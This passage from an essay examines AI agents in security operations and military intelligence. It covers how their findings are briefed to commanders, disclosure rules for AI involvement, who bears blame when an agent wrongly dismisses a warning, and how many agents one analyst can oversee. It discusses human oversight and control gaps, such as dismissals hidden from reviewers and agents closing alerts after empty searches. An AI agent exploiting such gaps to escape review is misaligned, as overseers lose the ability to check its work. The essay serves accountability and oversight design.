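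A minister can't read error rates, so the findings have to be simplified, but a single rating leaves out the reason for the doubt. Suppose two findings both reach the commander as "likely", one because the agent sometimes misreads logs and the other because a report is unfinished. A phone call might settle the second but not the first. I would therefore keep one sentence with the judgement at every level, naming the fact most likely to change it. For the intrusion, that could be "Group A likely (67%); depends on an unfinished report; answer due 13:00", which still fits on a slide.

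Presentation can also make a result look more certain than it is. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* summarises research on experts who use such technology to show people possible futures. When the experts showed the output directly to lay audiences, the future looked so certain that the audiences no longer saw a need for expert guidance. Experts who showed only selected output preserved more of the uncertainty and kept their role. This is a reason not to show a commander the agent's own screen without explanation. But an analyst who chooses what to show can leave out whatever contradicts them, so the full record should remain available.

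### How senior officials react to AI-supported intelligence

The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Turing Institute study. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, mainly analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a fictional threat to an election, using intelligence that the researchers had invented and attributed to a machine-learning classifier.

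The officials examined this intelligence much more closely than they normally examine other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from non-AI sources. A minority wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the model. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant, who knew little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

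They also trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes. They would use its output to start an investigation, but wouldn't take high-stakes action on it alone. A commander with the same attitude would accept that a certain address contacted the payroll server, but question the agent's claim about who was behind it. The university analysts made a similar distinction when they kept the agent's lookups and changed its verdicts.

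Hughes and colleagues conclude that the main assessment should always make sense to a non-technical reader, with technical details available on request. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings just before important decisions. A SOC could put the eight sentences on one page and the supporting records in an annex, and have an engineer on call who knows how the agent works.

The officials in the study knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious. Hughes and colleagues describe no comparison group that saw the same intelligence without the AI label. The study also did not cover operational and tactical decisions, which are the kind an incident commander makes. The fieldwork ended in January 2024, and the researchers expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became more familiar.

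Newer work has not filled these gaps. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), also from the Turing Institute, examines AI in British military command. It draws on literature and on interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and leaders of AI adoption, and identifies technological limits and legal accountability among the main problems. Interviews can't show whether a commander would act differently if given a better brief. No published experiment seems to have given commanders the same cyber findings, some of them wrong, with and without a statement of the agent's role. Such a test would show whether disclosure helps commanders reject the wrong findings or just makes them doubt all the findings.

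### Should the commander know which parts the agent produced?

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, requires US intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can withhold the notice to protect operations, sources or security. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with AI's help, and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. ODNI signed the directive in January 2025, and a later technical amendment left these provisions in place.

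The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced". An agent that proposed the weights for three observations surely influenced the result substantially, but one that translated a log entry may not have. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to unmodified AI tools that anyone can use for free, so the disclosure rule could fail to cover an analyst who got help from a public chatbot.

In December 2024, ODNI also updated its standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that the new version covers services powered by AI. According to an explainer by Pangea Research, it addresses how analysts document their use of an AI tool, which Directives 203 and 206 don't. But it covers open and commercial sources, so it would offer little guidance on an agent that searches a SOC's own logs.

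The first argument for letting the analyst's endorsement suffice is that the analyst knows the agent's error rates and has already taken them into account, so a commander who discounts the finding again would be counting the same doubt twice. Participants in the Turing study generally agreed that most final products need only state that AI played a part. They warned that too much detail about a tool can overload decision-makers or lead them to give it more weight than other sources. Labels may also lose their meaning as AI spreads, because readers learn nothing from a label that appears on every page. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill expect AI to play a growing part across a broad range of command activities.

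This argument assumes that the endorsement reflects a real check. McMahon proposed adding a rule to Directive 203 that analysts using generative AI must rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Their ability to explain is easy to test by asking questions. Independent judgement is harder to test, since an analyst who read the agent's 88% before thinking about the case can't easily say what they would have concluded without it. McMahon also notes that analysts may not know where AI has shaped the material they receive, and they can't vouch for steps they don't know about.

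A commander also can't tell from an endorsement whether two findings share a weakness. Suppose two teams separately report that group A is responsible. If both used the same agent, they may have made the same mistake, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Each team's analyst could have checked the work honestly and still be unable to warn the commander, because neither knows whether the other team used the same agent.

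On balance, the briefer should tell the commander about the agent's part when the decision depends on a judgement the agent proposed, or on a claim that nobody has checked by other means. Its use for translation, formatting and routine searches can go in the annex. The briefer should also say what the analyst checked, since "AI-assisted" could mean anything from an hour's verification to a glance. Sentence 8 of the defensible brief does this in 25 words and gives the commander a reason to ask the second team which agent it used.

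## Who answers when the recommendation is wrong

A commander can act on a careful brief and still suffer a disaster because the finding was false. Somebody then has to explain the mistake, and somebody may have to pay for the damage or lose a job. Punishing the AI agent would achieve nothing, so these burdens fall on its developer, the organisation that deployed it, the senior analyst and the commander.

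Being responsible for a task can mean doing it, explaining it, deciding what follows from it, or bearing the consequences. A human analyst who investigates an alert alone has nearly all of these duties. When an AI agent does part of the work, each duty has to be divided.

| Duty | Developer | Organisation that fielded the agent | Senior analyst | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Builds and tests the agent | Connects its data sources and staffs the review | Checks the finding and adds local knowledge | States what they need to know and by when |
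| Explaining it | How the agent works and where it fails | Why it chose this agent and these limits | What supports the finding and what nobody checked | Why they acted on the brief |
| Deciding | Which uses to sell the agent for | Which alerts the agent may close alone | What to conclude and whether to sign | What to do and which risks to accept |
| Bearing the consequences | Repairs the fault and pays what it owes under contract or law | Pays for the harm and disciplines careless managers | Answers for careless checks or a misleading brief | Answers to superiors for the outcome |

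The last row combines compensation and blame, which people often confuse. An organisation can pay for damage even if everyone involved acted sensibly, but it is fair to blame a person only if they acted badly, given what they knew and could do.

### What US military policy requires

Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), the key elements of command are authority and responsibility, and only a commissioned or warrant officer can be a commander, so an AI agent can't hold command, however many choices it makes. Army doctrine has long held that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. A human subordinate who receives authority must also account to the commander for using it. An agent can't do that, so the commander needs to know which person will account for its work.

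The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, also quotes its requirement that personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the National Defense University, read the directive as mandating human involvement in all operational uses of AI. Their reading is broader than the wording Wood quotes. A directive on weapons also gives little guidance for an agent that reads security logs. ODNI's Directive 505 is a better guide for intelligence staff, and under it they remain accountable for their conclusions.

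These rules clearly require a commander to answer to superiors for the outcome, but they don't settle who deserves blame for a false finding. People disagree about this partly because they have different mistakes in mind.

### The analyst who signs

The simplest position is that the senior analyst who signs a finding is fully responsible for it, as they would be for a human junior's work. The analyst can't observe a human junior's reasoning directly any more than an AI's, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. Similarly, US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give them final authority over it, even if the autopilot does most of the flying.

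*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed but untested framework for teams that work with AI, requires a named human owner for every AI output. Bara argues that without one, reviews after a failure can't identify who owned the work, and teams learn to avoid blame instead of correcting the problem.

Signing a finding doesn't give an analyst the power to check it. An analyst can fairly answer for a finding they examined before signing, but not for hundreds of alerts that the agent closed overnight without showing the analyst. A human junior would also take a share of the blame, and shifting that share to the senior treats the senior more harshly than before.

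### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. To be responsible for an action, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because explosions aren't part of normal use.

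A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit this arrangement. The manufacturer can't predict what it will do after learning from its surroundings, and the operator can't control it. Blaming either would be unjust, which leaves a gap in responsibility. In some accidents, society already accepts that nobody is at fault and shares the cost, for example through insurance.

Matthias rejects the idea of having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. He gives the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If every such machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He adds that a person cannot supervise a machine that works too fast to follow or has information the person lacks.

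In a SOC, the expert is present, so the objection doesn't apply to a finding that the senior analyst has time to examine. But the SOC uses the agent because it has too few people to read every alert, so the objection applies much more to dismissed alerts.

The argument is weaker where the kind of mistake is predictable. An organisation that has tested an agent can know that it often closes alerts after empty searches, as the ALERT-BENCH agents did, even though nobody can foresee which particular alert it will wrongly close. If the organisation then lets the agent close such alerts without human review, it has chosen to accept those mistakes. Matthias replies that statistics about a machine can't guarantee its behaviour in a single case. That is a good defence for the analyst on duty, but a poor one for the manager who read the test results and set the rule.

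Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability for damage, together for most of the argument. Separating them narrows the gap, since an organisation can agree in advance to pay for its agent's mistakes whether or not anyone deserves blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that blame will fall on the nearest human even if that person had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

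Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because their readings suggested there was too much water. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

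Certification can build this pattern into a system. After ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take control. A series of alarms confused them, and they crashed within four and a half minutes. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be at fault. A SOC would create the same problem if it treated an agent as reliable whenever a human could overrule it.

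Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had identified the cause. Before blaming anyone, a SOC could likewise reconstruct what the agent displayed.

Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The crumple zone is therefore a good warning against blaming one person for everything, but an inquiry can't use it to decide how much blame that person deserves. Elish is also writing about public perception rather than legal liability, so a court might divide responsibility differently from the newspapers.

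### Handlers and dogs

A person may be able to take responsibility for a system without understanding its inner workings. Wood compares opaque AI with a combat assault dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but has trained with it, knows which situations confuse it, and answers for its mistakes. Deciding when to remove the muzzle is a central part of the job. Wood argues that an AI system's handler should likewise halt its use when the risk is too great, even after an officer has ordered a task.

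The argument depends on a demanding condition that a hurried organisation could easily drop. Wood wants handlers to take part from the training phase, learn what data the system uses, try to trick or break it, help investigate failures, and have a say in any retraining. Buying a system and then naming someone as its handler would not be enough, just as a trained dog can't be expected to obey a stranger.

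Wood gives several reasons not to take the comparison too far. A mistake in one AI system can spread across a network, and an enemy can corrupt its training data. People may also grow so attached to a machine that they take risks to save it.

SOC analysts usually can't take part in training a commercial language model, and the developer may replace the model just as they get to know it. A dog handler also notices when the dog bites the wrong person, whereas analysts seldom see when the agent wrongly dismisses a warning. They could therefore become good at spotting its false alarms but remain nearly unable to tell when it has missed a warning.

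Running simulated attacks before the agent goes live and after every model change would give analysts some experience of these errors. Wood offers a philosophical argument and a sketch of how to apply it, so the idea still needs a trial with real teams.

### One missed warning, five versions

An invented case shows where these positions lead to different answers. At 02:40, a contractor's account logs in to the server that schedules fuel deliveries for a military base, and detection software raises an alert. The agent searches ten minutes of login records, finds no other activity by the account and closes the alert as benign. It closes 600 alerts that night. At 06:00 the senior analyst reports "no threat", and the commander sends out the fuel trucks. An intruder has changed the schedule, so the trucks go to the wrong depot and a field hospital runs out of generator fuel.

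The fair division of blame depends on what the analyst could see, check and refuse.

| Dismissal visible? | Time to check? | Free to refuse? | Who is mainly at fault for the false "no threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The analyst, who could have checked the warning and didn't |
| No | Yes | Yes | The organisation, for accepting a display that hid dismissals; the developer too, if it concealed this limit |
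| Yes | No | Yes | The analyst, for not disclosing that the warning was unchecked; whoever set the deadline, if it had no good reason |
| Yes | Yes | No | Whoever insisted on "no threat"; the analyst too, if they didn't check or object |
| No | No | No | The organisation and whoever imposed these conditions |

An entry in a list of 600 is not enough to make a closed alert visible. If the agent had marked the login as one of four alerts it closed after finding nothing, the analyst would have known where to look.

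Under the rule that the signer is fully responsible, the analyst takes the blame in all five versions. This is plainly unfair in the last one, where the analyst couldn't see the warning, check it or change the brief. Elish's concept is also most useful there, because the analyst's name is on the brief and a hasty inquiry might stop at that. Somebody chose the display, the deadline and the rule against refusing, and those choices were all predictable, even if, as Matthias could say, nobody predicted this particular dismissal.

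The handlers argument matters most in the second version. An analyst who had tested the agent might know that it closes alerts after short searches that find nothing, and might have asked how many it had closed that way, while an analyst without this training would have had no reason to ask.

Even when the analyst can't check the warning and can't be blamed for missing the attack, they may still be at fault for wording the brief as if they had ruled it out. "No threat" is a claim about the network. The analyst could instead have said, "We have found no threat, but the agent closed 600 alerts overnight and we haven't reviewed them." That would have been true in every version, and the analyst was free to say it in all but the last two.

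An honest warning also changes the commander's position, much as Matthias's operating manual does for a machine's operator. A commander who hears that nobody has reviewed the dismissals can delay the trucks, confirm the schedule by telephone or accept the risk. A commander who sends the trucks anyway does so knowingly, and may be right to if the hospital needs fuel within the hour. The commander answers for the lost fuel in all five versions, but deserves blame only for choices such as ignoring a warning or setting a needless deadline.

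### Five conditions for fair accountability

Changing the facts of the case suggests what a senior analyst needs before it is fair to blame them for an agent's mistake.

| Condition | What it requires | Who should provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The analyst can open the agent's dismissals, queries and results | Developer and organisation |
| Time | The analyst has enough minutes to check what they sign | Organisation, and the commander who sets the deadline |
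| Competence | The analyst knows the agent's common failures and can do the lookups without it | Organisation, with test results from the developer |
| Authority to reject | The analyst can answer "unknown" or overrule the agent without a penalty | Organisation and commander |
| Record | The software logs who saw and changed what, and when | Developer and organisation |

If a condition is missing, whoever could have provided it should answer for its absence. An analyst who knows a condition is missing still has to say so in the brief.

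In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. They propose required human checkpoints and decision logs that an outsider can audit. They allow this ability to come from authority over the system's design instead of control at the moment of decision. That suits the person who chooses what an agent may close, but it wouldn't help the night-shift analyst, who didn't make that choice.

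Analysts may have the authority on paper to reject drafts, but they can't use it freely if doing so gets them bad performance reviews for closing too few tickets. A SOC could test for this problem by giving analysts a few drafts with too little evidence and checking whether anybody answers "unknown".

The record lets someone else find out whether the analyst was at fault, which depends on the other conditions: access, time, competence and authority. In the fuel case, it should include the search period, what appeared on the analyst's screen, when the commander asked for the brief, and any changes to the wording after the analyst wrote it. These details would support an analyst who objected, and would also show if the analyst never opened the warning. The record also has to show who chose the agent's settings, so that it protects junior staff as well as their managers.

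An attack can succeed even with all five conditions in place. The intruder might have altered the login records so well that a six-month search would also have found nothing. In that case nobody may deserve blame, and this part of Matthias's gap remains. The organisation should bear the losses and explain what happened without looking for a culprit.

### How many agents one person can answer for

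The time condition limits how much work one person can take responsibility for:

findings per shift = minutes available for review ÷ minutes per check

An analyst with six hours for review can check 72 findings if each takes five minutes, or 20 if each takes 18 minutes. If each agent drafts 12 findings per shift, the analyst can answer for six agents at the faster rate but only one at the slower. A single agent that drafts 100 findings per shift is too much at either rate. The number of agents therefore matters less than how many findings they produce and how long each takes to check.

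Bara points out that an AI system can write a 20-page report in seconds, while a person may need hours to validate it. If an organisation gives one analyst 200 findings per shift, each finding has a named owner, but most will go unchecked.

An agent can dismiss too many alerts for analysts to review and answer for each one. In a SOC with 24,000 alerts a day, an agent might close 90%, or 21,600. Checking each for five minutes would take 1,800 hours, or 300 six-hour review shifts, every day. A manager can instead answer for the agent's filtering as a whole: which alerts it may close, how many simulated attacks it missed in testing, and who investigates when the miss rate rises.

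Supervising ten agents differs from supervising ten people, because agents that share a model may all misread the same kind of login on the same night. The supervisor needs the authority to stop them all at once and a way to keep the most important work going by hand.

### Coworkers, teams of agents and options in seconds

These limits matter more as governments expand their plans for AI. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would give analysts AI "coworkers", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He said they would help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the standards for analysis, but wouldn't do analysts' thinking for them. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. In 2025 the agency had more than 300 AI projects and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

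A key judgement is a report's main conclusion, so drafting one is hard to separate from thinking. If the same model also checks the judgement against the standards, it will be reviewing its own work, and self-review added errors in ALERT-BENCH. Defense One doesn't report who reviewed the AI-generated report or whether anybody rejected an earlier draft. Readers would learn more about accountability from those details than from knowing that the report was the first of its kind.

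The plan for teams of agents puts the most strain on officers' time and competence. An officer who manages eight agents needs enough time to check their work. Some of the officers who will manage agents in ten years are only starting their careers now, and by then they may have had little practice doing the work themselves.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of tools that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the Pentagon stressed that the tools don't select or strike targets on their own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

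A commander who picks one of three options is in charge of that choice, but the agent has already selected which three to show and may have left out the best one. Annett and Giordano warn that this kind of filtering and ranking narrows human judgement before it begins. An analyst who needs five minutes per option can't check three within seconds, so the commander must either wait or act on unchecked options. It is fair to hold the commander accountable for acting on them if the commander knew that nobody had checked them and could safely have waited.

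Organisations also have to know which agents they are running. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that many offices were building agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If that is right, some agents will have no named owner when they fail. A register listing each agent's owner, permissions and last test would be a modest start. Agents that aren't on it shouldn't have access to operational data.

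### The case for more autonomy

Requiring human approval for everything can also cause harm. Suppose a SOC's analysts have time to read 60% of alerts, and they recognise 95% of the attacks in those. If attacks are as common in the unread alerts as in the read ones, the SOC misses 43% of attacks. An agent that read every alert and missed 10% of attacks would protect the network far better, even if nobody reviewed its individual dismissals. Requiring a person to check each dismissal would keep responsibility clear, but many more attacks would succeed.

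Speed can matter as much as accuracy. Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents reduce weeks of analysts' work to an afternoon. This is one enthusiast's account, not a measurement, but even a much smaller gain could let a commander act before an attacker finishes. Automation can also be safer overall despite memorable failures. Elish, who criticizes how people assign blame after crashes, agrees that highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer.

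Military doctrine already accepts that a commander can't approve every step. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* quotes a passage saying that the Army's approach, called mission command, "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution". The same method could work for AI agents if a person answers for the limits on what the agents may do. An agent has no duty to account for how it used its freedom, so whoever gives it more autonomy should take on more responsibility.

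Annett and Giordano suggest deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. These principles conflict when a situation is both dangerous and urgent, such as when an intruder changes the fuel schedule ten minutes before the trucks leave. It is best to resolve this conflict beforehand, while the commander still has time to hear objections.

A commander could authorise the AI agent to block outside access to the scheduling server for 15 minutes whenever an unfamiliar account changes a delivery. Drivers would continue with their last confirmed orders while the analyst investigated. If the change turned out to be legitimate and the block delayed a delivery, the commander would answer for approving the rule, and the analyst for what they did during those 15 minutes.
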